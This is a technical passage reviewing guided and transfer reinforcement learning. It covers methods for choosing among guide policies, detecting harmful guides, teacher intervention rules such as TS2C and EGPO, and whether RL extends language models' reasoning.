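None of these researchers reported harm separately from reward or success, so how well a better early score indicates safety depends on the task. The link is closest in Keepaway, where every episode ends with a failure and the reward is the time until it happens. If losing the ball counts as harm, keepers that begin with 7.8-second episodes initially cause about 460 failures per hour of play. Keepers that begin with Ringworld's rules cause about 300, and those that begin with Knight Joust's cause about 260. Knight Joust was therefore the better guide for limiting early failures, even though it added nothing to the total.

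The e-puck's score is much harder to interpret. If the points for driving forward and the penalty near walls add up, a robot that drives forward for 300 steps in open space and turns safely for the other 200 scores 300. A robot that drives forward for 400 steps and spends 100 steps too close to a wall gets the same score. A faster learner could therefore earn a higher score while getting too close to the walls more often. The simulator measured the distance to the wall at every step, so Plisnier and colleagues could have plotted the number of close approaches with almost no extra work.

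In the office, early reward doesn't measure collisions. A guide that leads the robot quickly to the right room probably reduces blocked moves, but it might also take a route along the walls. Fernández and Veloso could have counted attempted moves into walls, which would be collisions on a physical robot.

The OpenVLA tests have a similar gap, because a success rate counts an arm that stops short of a cube and one that knocks it off the table as equal failures. Training took place in simulation, so no equipment was damaged, but we can't tell from the results what would have happened if the arm had learned on real equipment. Return also dropped for a while after the model's hints ended, even though success stayed level or improved. Since reward doesn't always track success, there is no reason to expect it to track harm more reliably.

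Safety studies by Yang et al., Huang et al., and Wendl et al. all measured cost or crashes during training, which is better evidence about early harm than a jumpstart in reward.

#### The guide's own training

Most of the comparisons also leave out the guide's training. The e-puck paper has the word "blah" where the number of episodes the guide needed should be. In Keepaway the number is known. The Ringworld player needed 25,000 episodes, more than three times the roughly 8,000 episodes in 40 hours of Keepaway play, at an average of about 18.5 seconds each. Ringworld is a simple grid whose episodes take little computation, so the trade may well be worthwhile, but counting only Keepaway time ignores this training.

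The savings are harder to account for when the pretrained policy is a large model. Moroncelli and colleagues measured savings in simulator steps taken by the learner, but they acknowledge that models such as OpenVLA often need resource-intensive fine-tuning for each environment, and that running one during training takes extra time and memory. A lab with a fast simulator might therefore finish sooner with PPO alone. The steps saved would matter much more to a lab that trains on a physical arm.

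Fernández and Veloso did include the guides' training in one experiment. In each of ten runs, their robot learned 50 office tasks in random order. Its only guides were policies it had learned earlier in the same sequence, and no training took place outside that sequence. The average score rose to more than 0.2, compared with about 0.12 when the robot learned every task from scratch. This gain depends on having many related tasks in one building, and the score does not count collisions with walls.

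## Choosing among guides and detecting a bad one

In Fernández and Veloso's office navigation experiments, guides trained for goals far from the new one made learning worse than having no guide, even though each was perfect at its own task. A designer with several guides therefore has to find out which one suits the new task, preferably before a bad one does damage.

### How a guide misleads a learner

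Many bad guides head for the goal they were trained to reach. Deng, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a guide in a grid of four rooms where the goal was always in the upper-left room. In the new task, the goal was sometimes in the lower-right room, and following the guide then took the learner to the wrong place.

A guide can also waste experience on irrelevant states. In another of their tests, the agent had to fetch a key to open a locked door in the new grid. The guide had trained without doors or keys, so the steps it controlled before the agent had the key taught the learner little about finding one.

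A change in dynamics is more dangerous. *RIFT* (2026) points out that a change in friction, payload or body structure can make the same state and action lead to a different next state. The guide's input may still look normal, so the guide may be as confident as usual. For example, a guide that learned to brake on dry asphalt will start braking at the same distance on ice, where the car takes longer to stop.

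Huang and colleagues distinguish advice that is safe but inefficient from advice that doesn't suit the new traffic. For example, suppose one guide for the five-square table learned with the parcel on the leftmost square, so it waits there, earning nothing and never falling. A second guide moves right to the parcel and then pushes against the wall until the episode ends. The new robot has its forward and backward drive wired the wrong way round. On it, the second guide reaches the parcel in four steps, then drives over the edge 16 times.

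With a discount factor of 0.9, the dangerous guide earns 0.73 and the slow one earns 0, so a designer who judges them by reward alone would choose the dangerous guide.

### PRQ-learning: choosing by average return

Fernández and Veloso's method for choosing among guides, PRQ-learning, keeps an average return W for each guide and for the learner. All the averages start at zero. In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

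1. It chooses one policy at random, using the probabilities below.
2. If it has chosen a guide, it runs π-reuse with that guide. If it has chosen the learner, the learner takes its best-looking action at every step.
3. It updates the Q-function throughout, then adds the episode's return to the chosen policy's average.
4. It raises the parameter τ, which starts at 0, by 0.05.

The probability of choosing policy j is a *softmax* of the averages:

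$$P(j)=\frac{e^{\tau W_j}}{\sum_p e^{\tau W_p}}$$

Fernández and Veloso call τ a temperature, but a higher τ makes the choice less random, the opposite of a temperature in physics. Suppose two guides and the learner have the averages in this table.

| Policy | Average return | Probability at τ = 5 (after 100 episodes) | Probability at τ = 50 (after 1,000 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide A | 0.20 | 48% | 99.3% |
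| Guide B | 0.05 | 23% | 0.05% |
| Learner | 0.10 | 29% | 0.7% |

If the learner's average later rises to 0.30 while τ is 50, the learner's probability becomes 99.3%, so no one has to decide in advance when to withdraw the guides.

In the office, a library of three unsuitable guides did about as well as learning from scratch with a greedy policy, whereas a single unsuitable guide did worse. With one suitable guide in the library, the average return passed 0.1 within 500 episodes and ended above 0.25. When Fernández and Veloso tested guides separately, the best one was significantly ahead after only 25 episodes.

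But an average reacts slowly to improvement, so PRQ-learning could keep choosing a guide after the learner has become much better. Suppose the learner in the table has run 100 episodes and would now earn 0.35 in each new one. It would need 67 more episodes to raise its average above Guide A's 0.20. If the averages stayed as they are, PRQ-learning would choose the learner only about once in the next 1,000 episodes, because τ keeps rising.

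PRQ-learning also offers little protection at the start. When τ is 0, all policies are equally likely to be chosen, so with two guides the untrained learner has full control in a third of the first episodes. On the table, it would fall four times in each of those episodes.

### Treating guides as slot machines

Mahmud, Hawasly and colleagues (2013), in *Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer*, objected that this scheme switches to ordinary Q-learning within each episode even when a guide is already optimal. With Fernández and Veloso's settings, a guide with an optimal 31-step route chooses only about 16 of those steps on average. The learner chooses the rest, often badly early in training.

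EXP-3-Transfer treats the choice among guides as a *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each guide is one machine, and Q-learning is another. The chosen policy controls the whole episode, so an optimal guide can keep acting optimally. After each episode, the algorithm divides the return by the probability of choosing that policy. A return of 0.5 from a policy chosen 10% of the time counts as 5, which makes up for the episodes in which that policy didn't run.

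With c guides and T episodes, the algorithm's average return falls short of any remaining guide's expected return by at most

$$2.63\,\sqrt{\frac{(c+1)\ln(c+1)}{T}}$$

as a share of the largest possible range of returns. With 4 guides and 10,000 episodes, this is about 7.5%. With 300 guides it is more than 100%, so the bound says nothing. Mahmud and colleagues therefore group similar past tasks and keep one guide from each group.

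They argue that including Q-learning as an option also prevents negative transfer. That seems too strong, because the proof treats Q-learning's returns as fixed in advance. If the algorithm runs Q-learning in only a tenth of the episodes, Q-learning gets a tenth of the practice, unless it also learns from the guides' episodes.

In simulated surveillance tasks, EXP-3-Transfer with grouping earned more reward than PRQ-learning without it, especially with 300 previous tasks. Grouping made PRQ-learning worse. Mahmud and colleagues suspect this is because PRQ-learning uses its guides mainly to explore, so it loses variety when some are removed.

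#### When the old scheme sticks to a guide

Li and Zhang (2018), in *An Optimal Online Method of Selecting Source Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found a different fault in PRQ-learning. In one task, the new goal lay on the way to a guide's old goal. In 2 of 10 runs, PRQ-learning ended up repeatedly choosing that guide instead of the learner. This is compatible with Mahmud and colleagues' objection because the algorithm can choose the same guide every time and still hand over to the learner partway through each episode.

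Li and Zhang choose between guided and unguided episodes on a fixed schedule. In episode k, the agent uses a guide with probability 1500/(k + 1500), which falls to one half by episode 1,500. Otherwise it learns by ordinary ε-greedy exploration. When it uses a guide, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$W_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where n is the number of guided episodes so far and n_j is the number with guide j. The second term is a bonus for guides that the agent has rarely tried. Li and Zhang prove that the reward lost to poor choices of guide grows only with the logarithm of the number of guided episodes, and that the learner eventually reaches the optimal policy.

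The experiments used a much smaller bonus than the theorem, replacing the 2 in the formula with 0.0049. After 500 guided episodes, 100 of them with a particular guide, the original bonus for that guide would be 0.35, more than most returns in the office, while the smaller one would be about 0.017. With the smaller bonus, the agent almost stopped choosing irrelevant guides after 500 episodes, while PRQ-learning still chose them about 10% of the time. When no guide was suitable, the method did about as well as Q-learning, while PRQ-learning levelled off early because it had stopped exploring.

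This method sacrifices some safety, however. To keep each guide's expected return constant, as the bandit theory requires, Li and Zhang mix the guide's actions with random ones instead of the learner's. On the five-square table, even with a perfect guide, the robot would fall 1.4 times per guided episode, the same as under π-reuse with an untrained learner, and this rate would not drop as the learner improved.

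### Working out what kind of task it is

A bandit method learns about one guide at a time. Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, use each trial to judge all the guides at once. Beforehand, they run every guide on every known type of task and record the results. In the new task, the agent keeps a *belief* β, a probability for each type t, and updates it after observing a signal σ from guide π:

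$$\beta_{\text{new}}(t)\;\propto\;P(\sigma\mid t,\pi)\,\beta(t)$$

In one example, a robot golfer has four clubs and can't measure the distance to the hole. It has practised on holes 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards away, and the new hole is 179 yards away. It first uses a club that averages 215 yards, and observes only that the ball went 20 to 50 yards too far. If shots with that club are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 yards, the probability the robot assigns to the new hole being like the 170-yard one rises from 25% to about 96%. The robot then switches to the club that averages 180 yards, the best of the four for this hole, without having tried the other two.

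With 68 guides in a simulated wildlife reserve, several versions of the method settled on a type of task within about 15 episodes, compared with the 68 needed to try each guide once. But two versions had not settled after 50 episodes, so the rule for choosing the next guide matters. The method only selects policies from its library and does not learn new ones.

*Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) updates the belief after every step, using the state, action, reward and next state, so the agent can change guides mid-episode. In a navigation task similar to the agent's earlier ones, this raised the average return from −193 to −55.

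A belief can be badly wrong if the new task matches none of the known types. The beliefs across known types must add up to 1, so if the observations have a probability of one in a million under one type and one in a billion under another, the first type gets a belief of 99.9% even though neither fits well. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary Bayesian Policy Reuse on unfamiliar tasks, and it scored only 34 at balancing a pole, compared with 96 for their version, which can learn a new policy.

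Their version detects an unfamiliar task by its low average return over several episodes. In the pole task, a low return means the pole has already tipped too far or fallen. The models that update the belief also give the probability, before scaling, of each observation under each known type. A designer could therefore stop the guide as soon as the observations were improbable under every known type.

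### Finding a dangerous guide by running it

All these methods have to run at least one guide to learn anything, and the bandit methods may have to run a bad one many times. EXP-3-Transfer can discard a guide only when another guide's average return is clearly higher. With four guides, the paper's confidence setting and returns scaled from 0 to 1, it needs about 220 episodes with each of two guides to discard the worse one when their averages differ by 0.2. If the worse guide earns less because it crashes the robot, many of those episodes may end in crashes.

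The designer could record harm separately and reject guides based on that harm instead of return. This would correct the ranking in the table example, but only after the robot had fallen. Rare harm is also hard to detect. A guide that causes an accident in 1% of episodes has an 82% chance of getting through 20 trials without one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the designer would need 299 trials in a row without an accident.

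Methods that hand control to a guide in an emergency have a related weakness. In Huang and colleagues' lane-changing method, a guide that is dangerous in the new traffic would get control when another car is already too close. Under the rule for adjusting the threshold, frequent intervention counts as evidence against the learner and cannot count against the guide.

### Checks before a guide acts

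#### Recorded data

Data already recorded in the new task can reveal some bad matches without trying the guide there. Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, uses such data to choose which earlier tasks to learn from. The method evaluates how well each set of earlier tasks helps predict values in the new one, and it can reject them all and learn from the new task's data alone. In simulations, this caused less negative transfer than pooling all the earlier tasks.

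Guo's method transfers value estimates, not actions, but a designer could screen guides in a similar way. It also measures how similar the states and actions are in two sets of recordings, but Guo warns that this similarity doesn't show that the rewards or dynamics match. The miswired robot's recordings, for example, could contain exactly the same squares and commands as the old robot's and differ only in the results of pushing. If nobody had recorded a push, no test of the data could find the fault. On a deeper table, one short push far from the edge would reveal it harmlessly.

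#### Familiarity to the guide

Deng and colleagues let the guide act only in states that resemble its training. A guide's action probabilities are a poor test of this. Suppose its network gives two actions scores of 10 and 6 in one state and 1 and −3 in another. The softmax depends only on the difference, so the first action has a probability of 98% in both. Deng and colleagues instead use

$$\varphi(s)=\log\sum_i e^{f_i(s)}$$

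where f_i is the score of action i. This is about 10 in the first state and 1 in the second. They argue that training tends to raise φ in the states a guide visits often, so a low value suggests an unfamiliar state. They also train the guide to separate familiar from unfamiliar states more sharply.

In the four-room task with a moving goal, a nearly optimal guide that advised only in familiar states improved learning by 46% over learning from scratch. The same guide improved it by only 6% when it advised everywhere. A guide at 70% of optimal performance improved it by 17% when advising everywhere, so a better guide wasn't always more useful without restricting advice to familiar states. Jump-start reinforcement learning did slightly worse than no guide.

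The check happens before the guide acts, as safety requires. But it assumes that the dynamics stay the same and that any difference between the tasks is visible in the state, so the miswired robot would pass the check on every square. The filter is also less useful when the tasks differ a lot. In a cooking game with new recipes and a new kitchen layout, it classified nearly every state as unfamiliar, and the researchers had to loosen it to get any advice.

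When the filter blocks the guide, the untrained learner acts instead. García and Fernández's PI-SRL instead used the guide in states unfamiliar to the *learner*. If a state is unfamiliar to both, neither method has a safe policy to fall back on, so the designer needs a third option, such as stopping the robot. Collecting examples of unfamiliar states can also be risky. In their main experiments, Deng and colleagues collected them by taking random actions in the new environment, although random samples of possible observations worked about as well.

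#### Simulation with a margin for error

A designer can test guides for harm directly in a simulator, as long as they allow for the simulator's errors. For example, they could apply Wendl and colleagues' pessimistic cost estimate, which includes a penalty for uncertainty, to several guides before deploying any of them.

Suppose the budget is 1 fall per episode. Guide A has a predicted 0.4 falls per episode and an uncertainty penalty of 0.3, while Guide B has a predicted 0.2 falls and a penalty of 1.5. Although B's prediction is lower, the designer should start with A, because A's total of 0.7 is within the budget and B's total of 1.7 exceeds it. Data gathered under A may later reduce the uncertainty about B enough to allow it. But if A never visits the states that B would visit, B's penalty will stay high and the robot may never use the better guide.

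## Guides that limit what the learner can achieve

Late in training, even a guide that suits the task can keep a capable learner from becoming better than the guide. Xue and colleagues give the example of a car behind a slow vehicle, where the learner's policy is to overtake and the guide's is to stay behind. If the guide takes over whenever the two policies disagree, the car never overtakes, and the learner can't learn what reward overtaking would bring.

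### Where the limit comes from

The guide can block a better action, as when policy shaping rules out the new robot's fast move on the five-square table. If that move covers two squares, the robot could reach the parcel in two steps and earn 0.9, but without it the robot needs four steps and earns 0.73.

In policy shaping, a guide can limit what the learner achieves. Plisnier and colleagues write that the learner is never bounded by its guide's performance, but this is too strong. It requires the guide to give every useful action some probability, and even then the guide can hold the learner back, because policy shaping multiplies their probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a robot's guide gives a fast move 0.1% and a slow move 99.9%. If the learner gives them 99% and 1%, the robot will make the fast move only 9% of the time. The learner would have to raise its probability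 for the fast move to 99.99% for the robot to make it 91% of the time.

The veto ends when the guide is removed, but missing data can limit the learner for much longer. Suppose a jump-start guide always turns left at the entrance to a building, and a shorter route to the goal starts on the right. While the guide takes the first steps, the learner gets data only from the route on the left. When the guide stops, the learner can turn right, but by then it has learned a good route on the left and has no data about the right. If the route on the right gives a reward only after ten particular moves in a row, with four options each time, random choices find it about once in a million tries.

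A reward for imitating the guide also limits the learner. Suppose overtaking takes three moves, and at each one the guide gives the necessary move a probability of 1% and staying behind a probability of 90%. With the imitation reward β log π_G, each of these moves earns the learner about 4.5β less than staying behind. If the task reward for overtaking is 6 higher than for following, the learner will overtake when β is 0.4, because the three moves reduce the imitation reward by 5.4, but not when β is 1, because they reduce it by 13.5. Giving the learner full control of the car doesn't remove this limit unless the designer also lowers β.

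Huang and colleagues let both intervention and imitation fade as the learner becomes safer, because they expect that relying too much on the guide may hinder the learner's final performance. But β may never reach zero, because it is also the algorithm's weight on cost. If the best policy reaches the cost limit, β generally has to stay positive to keep the learner within that limit, so some pull toward the guide remains.

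Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, limited how many times the guide could suggest an action, so that its influence would end. They found that the same amount of advice could have different effects depending on when the guide gave it, in tests on two small tasks, Mountain Car and Pac-Man.

Once the advice runs out, the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner. Q-learning with a separate estimate for every state and action will still eventually reach the best policy, whatever happened during a finite number of advised steps, if it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate falls at a suitable pace. Real training runs stop long before then, and Q-learning with neural networks has no such guarantee, so an early bias can affect the final policy.

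### How intervention ties training to the guide's return

Xue and colleagues analysed the limit mathematically. Let D be the average disagreement between the guide's and the learner's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 2. As before, ω is the share of that disagreement that falls in steps the guide controls. Their proof shows that the returns J of the behaviour policy and the guide satisfy

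$$\big|J(\pi_b)-J(\pi_G)\big| \;\le\; \frac{(1-\omega)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward per step. The behaviour policy differs from the guide only on the learner's steps, so its average difference from the guide is (1 − ω)D per step. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) adds up these differences over time, and the other allows for the amount of later reward that a single different action can change.

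The inequality prevents the behaviour policy from earning much less than the guide, which is the protection a designer wants, but also from earning much more. If the guide overrides every departure, ω is 1 and the two returns are equal. More intervention therefore ties training more closely to the guide, but it also widens the gap between the states seen in training and those the learner visits alone.

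In the main text of Xue and colleagues' paper, a misprint in this theorem puts the guide's return in the middle of the inequality as well as at both ends. The last line of the proof has the behaviour policy's return in the middle, which is clearly what they intended. The published theorem also replaces D with an expression based on the guide's entropy (how varied its choices are) and the intervention threshold. The entropy seems to have the wrong sign in that step, so the formula above keeps D.

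The bound is very loose, like Huang and colleagues' version, because 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 when the discount factor is 0.99. If D is 0.2 and half of the disagreement falls in guided steps, the bound allows a difference of 1,000 R_max, ten times the largest possible return. With the same D, the bound falls to 10 R_max only when ω reaches 99.5%.

Xue and colleagues conclude that the guide's performance limits how well earlier methods can perform during training. The theorem supports this only when the guide overrides the learner nearly every time it departs from the guide's choice. The theorem also holds for any intervention rule, including the one they propose, and it applies to the combined policy, not to the learner acting alone. The overtaking example is better evidence of a limit than the theorem, because it shows which action the guide blocks and why the learner never gets to try it.

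### Intervening only when the guide would do better

Xue and colleagues' own method, TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control), allows the learner to disagree with the guide as long as the disagreement doesn't cost much. Let Q_G(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and the guide acts from then on, and let V_G(s) be the expected return if the guide acts from the start. The guide takes over when

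$$V_G(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_L}\big[Q_G(s,a)\big] > m$$

where m is a margin and the average is over the actions the learner might choose. SAILR's rule has a similar form but compares expected costs instead of returns.

In the overtaking example, suppose the guide's expected return is 20 if it keeps following, and 23 if the learner pulls into the empty lane and the guide drives on from there. The guide would never pull out itself, but it does not intervene, because the move raises the expected return. A check based on how likely the guide is to choose the action would block the move.

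The rule still limits how badly training can go. The difference in return between the behaviour policy and the guide is a discounted sum over steps, in which each step contributes the value of the action taken minus the value of acting as the guide would. The guide's own steps contribute zero on average, and the learner's steps contribute at worst −m, because otherwise the guide would have taken over. Adding these up gives

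$$J(\pi_b) \;\ge\; J(\pi_G)-\frac{m}{1-\gamma}$$

Xue and colleagues used a margin of 1.2 in their driving tests. With a discount factor of 0.99, this allows a shortfall of up to 120, six times the reward of 20 for reaching the destination. This guarantee is not strong, but the multiplier is 100 instead of 10,000.

#### Estimating the guide's value

The rule depends on Q_G, which is not known in advance. TS2C therefore starts with a warm-up of 50,000 steps in which the guide drives with random noise added to its actions, so that the data cover more than its usual route. Ten critics learn to estimate Q_G from these data. After the warm-up, the guide takes over if the loss calculated from the critics' average exceeds the margin, or if the variance of their estimates for the learner's choice exceeds 2.5 (a standard deviation of about 1.6).

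The warm-up adds risk, since a noisy guide can crash where an undisturbed one would not. The check for disagreement can also limit what the learner achieves. In the published algorithm, the guide's critics learn only during the warm-up, so a region that is unfamiliar to them afterward stays unfamiliar however often the learner reaches it. If the best route leads through such a region, the guide may keep taking over there. SOOPER's model, by contrast, keeps learning throughout training, so its uncertainty can shrink.

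### Driving tests with weak guides

Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that can generate unlimited road layouts. They used 100 scenes for training and 50 others for testing, so a learner that only memorised the guide's actions on the training roads would do badly. The car earned reward for speed and distance, and incurred a cost of 1 for crashing or leaving its lane.

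The guides were three versions of one policy, saved at different stages of its training with PPO, so they had high, medium and low skill. The researchers compared TS2C with two other rules:

- **EGPO** replaces the learner's action when the guide would have been very unlikely to choose it.
- **Importance advising**, which comes from Torrey and Taylor, puts the guide in control when its estimated values differ widely between actions, because a bad choice would then be expensive. In the driving version, the researchers compared ten actions drawn from the guide's own policy.

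With the medium and low guides, learners trained with EGPO or importance advising stayed close to their guide's level. Learners trained with TS2C surpassed these guides and reached similar performance with all three guides within 200,000 steps. TS2C also had a lower training cost than EGPO and importance advising. With the medium guide, it performed better than unguided PPO and soft actor-critic and had a lower training cost.

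EGPO's guide continued to intervene often because the learner kept acting differently from it. With TS2C, intervention fell quickly once the learner took control. In one scene, a check like EGPO's kept the car behind a slower vehicle, while the TS2C learner moved left and overtook.

A version of TS2C that differed only in intervening according to action probabilities performed badly. This is the most direct evidence that the intervention rule accounts for much of the difference. Removing the group of critics or the penalty for needing help also hurt performance.

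Xue and colleagues also found that EGPO did very poorly with a guide trained using soft actor-critic, which they attribute to this guide's less varied choices. A designer could therefore limit what the learner can achieve just by choosing a guide whose choices vary little, even if it drives no worse than another.

EGPO had the best results at balancing a pendulum, where the action is a single number, but struggled with two simulated walking and hopping robots. Xue and colleagues suggest that the pendulum's guide needed only slight corrections, so keeping the learner close to it did not hurt performance.

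These results are good evidence that the intervention rule matters when the guide is weak, but they come from four runs per method. The comparison is also not quite fair to importance advising as Torrey and Taylor proposed it, because their guide would eventually have run out of advice, and the settings for the driving version include no such limit. EGPO was also designed for an expert guide. Its weakness still matters in practice, because *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* describes plans to replace the guide with a human, and a cautious human might also block overtaking.

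### Plans that need several departures

TS2C evaluates each departure from the guide separately, assuming the guide will act afterwards. This works for overtaking if the guide drives on once the car is in the empty lane. But suppose the guide always steers the car back behind the slow vehicle unless the car has already passed it. The table shows the total undiscounted return if the guide takes over after each stage.

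| What the learner does before the guide takes over | Total return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Pulls out | 18 |
| Pulls out and accelerates | 17 |
| Pulls out, accelerates and moves in ahead | 26 |

The complete manoeuvre is worth 6 more than following. But a learner that is certain to pull out appears to lose 2 by doing so, which is more than the margin of 1.2, so the guide takes over. The learner therefore never gets to make the remaining moves, which would pass the check because accelerating appears to lose only 1 and moving in ahead is a large gain.

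The rule averages the loss over the learner's possible actions, so a learner that has not settled on one action has more freedom. If it pulls out with probability 0.5 and otherwise follows, its average loss is only 1 and the guide lets it choose, so it may discover overtaking by chance. But once its probability of pulling out exceeds 0.6, the average loss exceeds 1.2 and the guide intervenes, just as the learner is beginning to prefer the better plan.

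A designer could raise the margin to 2.5. The guide would then allow the whole manoeuvre, but it would also allow every other choice with an expected loss of up to 2.5, and the guaranteed limit on the shortfall would rise from 120 to 250. The designer could instead make the learner the new guide once it is better than the old one. If the new guide would complete the manoeuvre, pulling out is worth 26 and the problem disappears. The designer would first have to show that the new guide is safe enough to take over in an emergency.

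SOOPER avoids this obstacle because its switch to the guide depends only on cost, so a temporary loss of reward never triggers it. Wendl and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, SOOPER converges to the best safe policy. A plan that looks dangerous until its last step would still trigger the switch, because SOOPER also assumes that the guide takes over after the next action.

### The price of more freedom

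To include safety in the rule, Xue and colleagues subtract w times the cost from the reward, where w is a weight the designer chooses. The expected cost C of training then satisfies

$$C(\pi_b) \;\le\; C(\pi_G)+\frac{m}{w(1-\gamma)}+\frac{J(\pi_b)-J(\pi_G)}{w}$$

(Their version multiplies the middle term by 1 − ω, which makes it smaller, so leaving that factor out gives a more cautious limit.) The last term means that the more the behaviour policy's reward exceeds the guide's, the more extra cost the guarantee allows.

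Suppose the guide's expected cost is 1, the margin is 1.2, the discount factor is 0.99 and the behaviour policy earns 50 more than the guide. The limit is then 1 + 12 + 5 = 18 with w = 10, and 1 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 2.7 with w = 100.

The same trade-off between reward and crashes applies at single steps. With w = 10, an action that adds 5 to the expected reward can add up to 0.62 expected crashes without bringing in the guide. Those crashes count as a loss of 6.2, so the net loss is 1.2, the most allowed before the guide steps in. With w = 100, the same action can add only 0.062 expected crashes. Raising w improves safety but makes the guide more likely to block a high-reward manoeuvre that carries a small risk.

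Averaging over the learner's actions can also let a dangerous action through. Suppose the learner has a 10% chance of swerving into traffic, which would reduce the combined return by 10, and otherwise acts as the guide would. The average loss is 1, which is below the margin, so the learner chooses under the rule, and the car swerves on one step in ten. Checking the action the learner has actually chosen, as SAILR and EGPO do, could prevent this, but the undecided learner in the overtaking example would then lose its chance to discover the manoeuvre.

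TS2C's low training cost in the driving tests shows that this drawback can be small in practice. But its guarantee still allows harm if enough reward offsets it. Methods with a separate cost budget don't have this problem, since their limit on cost stays the same however much reward the learner earns.

### Learners that surpass their guides

However, learners often surpass their guides, especially when the guide's influence fades. In Huang and colleagues' lane-changing tests, the learner drove faster than its guide with the same crash rate, and SOOPER's physical race car earned about twice its guide's reward. Plisnier and colleagues cite several earlier transfer studies in which learners outperformed their guides.

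These results show that a learner can outperform its guide, but they are less useful for deciding whether the guide held the learner back. Suppose a guide scores 40, its learner finishes at 60, and an unguided learner would have reached 90 with enough training. The guided learner has surpassed its guide, but its score is a third lower than it could have been. To detect this shortfall, researchers need to compare the learner's final performance with that of an unguided learner trained for long enough, or with that of a known best policy. In a dangerous task, they can usually make this comparison only in simulation.

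The successful guides for lane changing and for the race car both took over for safety reasons, and left the learner free to look for more reward as long as it stayed safe. EGPO's guide took over when the learner did something unusual. Fading out the guide matters more in that case, because a guide that blocks unusual actions blocks good ones along with bad, and an improving learner tries more good ones.

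Fading out the guide also removes its protection. A designer who wants the learner to surpass the guide but still needs a backup could remove the imitation reward and any check based on the guide's preferences, while keeping a check that blocks only actions the guide predicts will cause harm. The guide could still block a better action if it overestimated the danger, but it would no longer block one just because it was unfamiliar or slow to produce reward.

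### A related dispute about language models

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a language model beyond what its pretrained version could do. Here the pretrained policy is the learner's starting point, not a separate guide. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but that the original models solved more when both had many attempts. They concluded that training only made existing solutions more likely. A penalty for drifting from the original model, which resembles a lasting imitation reward, left success in one attempt about the same but greatly reduced success in 128. *ProRL* (2025) argued that longer training does bring new problems within reach. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested nine public models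 at standard limits on answer length. After correction for multiple tests, none was overtaken by its original when both had many attempts. With longer answers, two small models, including ProRL's, did fall behind their originals, but two larger ones did not. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that reinforcement learning narrowed what a model could solve only if supervised fine-tuning came first. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model to solve problems in 16 attempts that its starting version rarely solved in 1,024. Tests on three small models by Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, help reconcile these findings. Training helped only when the starting model sometimes produced a complete correct solution, because otherwise there was nothing to reward. The starting policy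 can therefore limit a language model much as a guide that never visits the right states limits a learner, but training can take the model well past its usual performance once it has a few successes to learn from.
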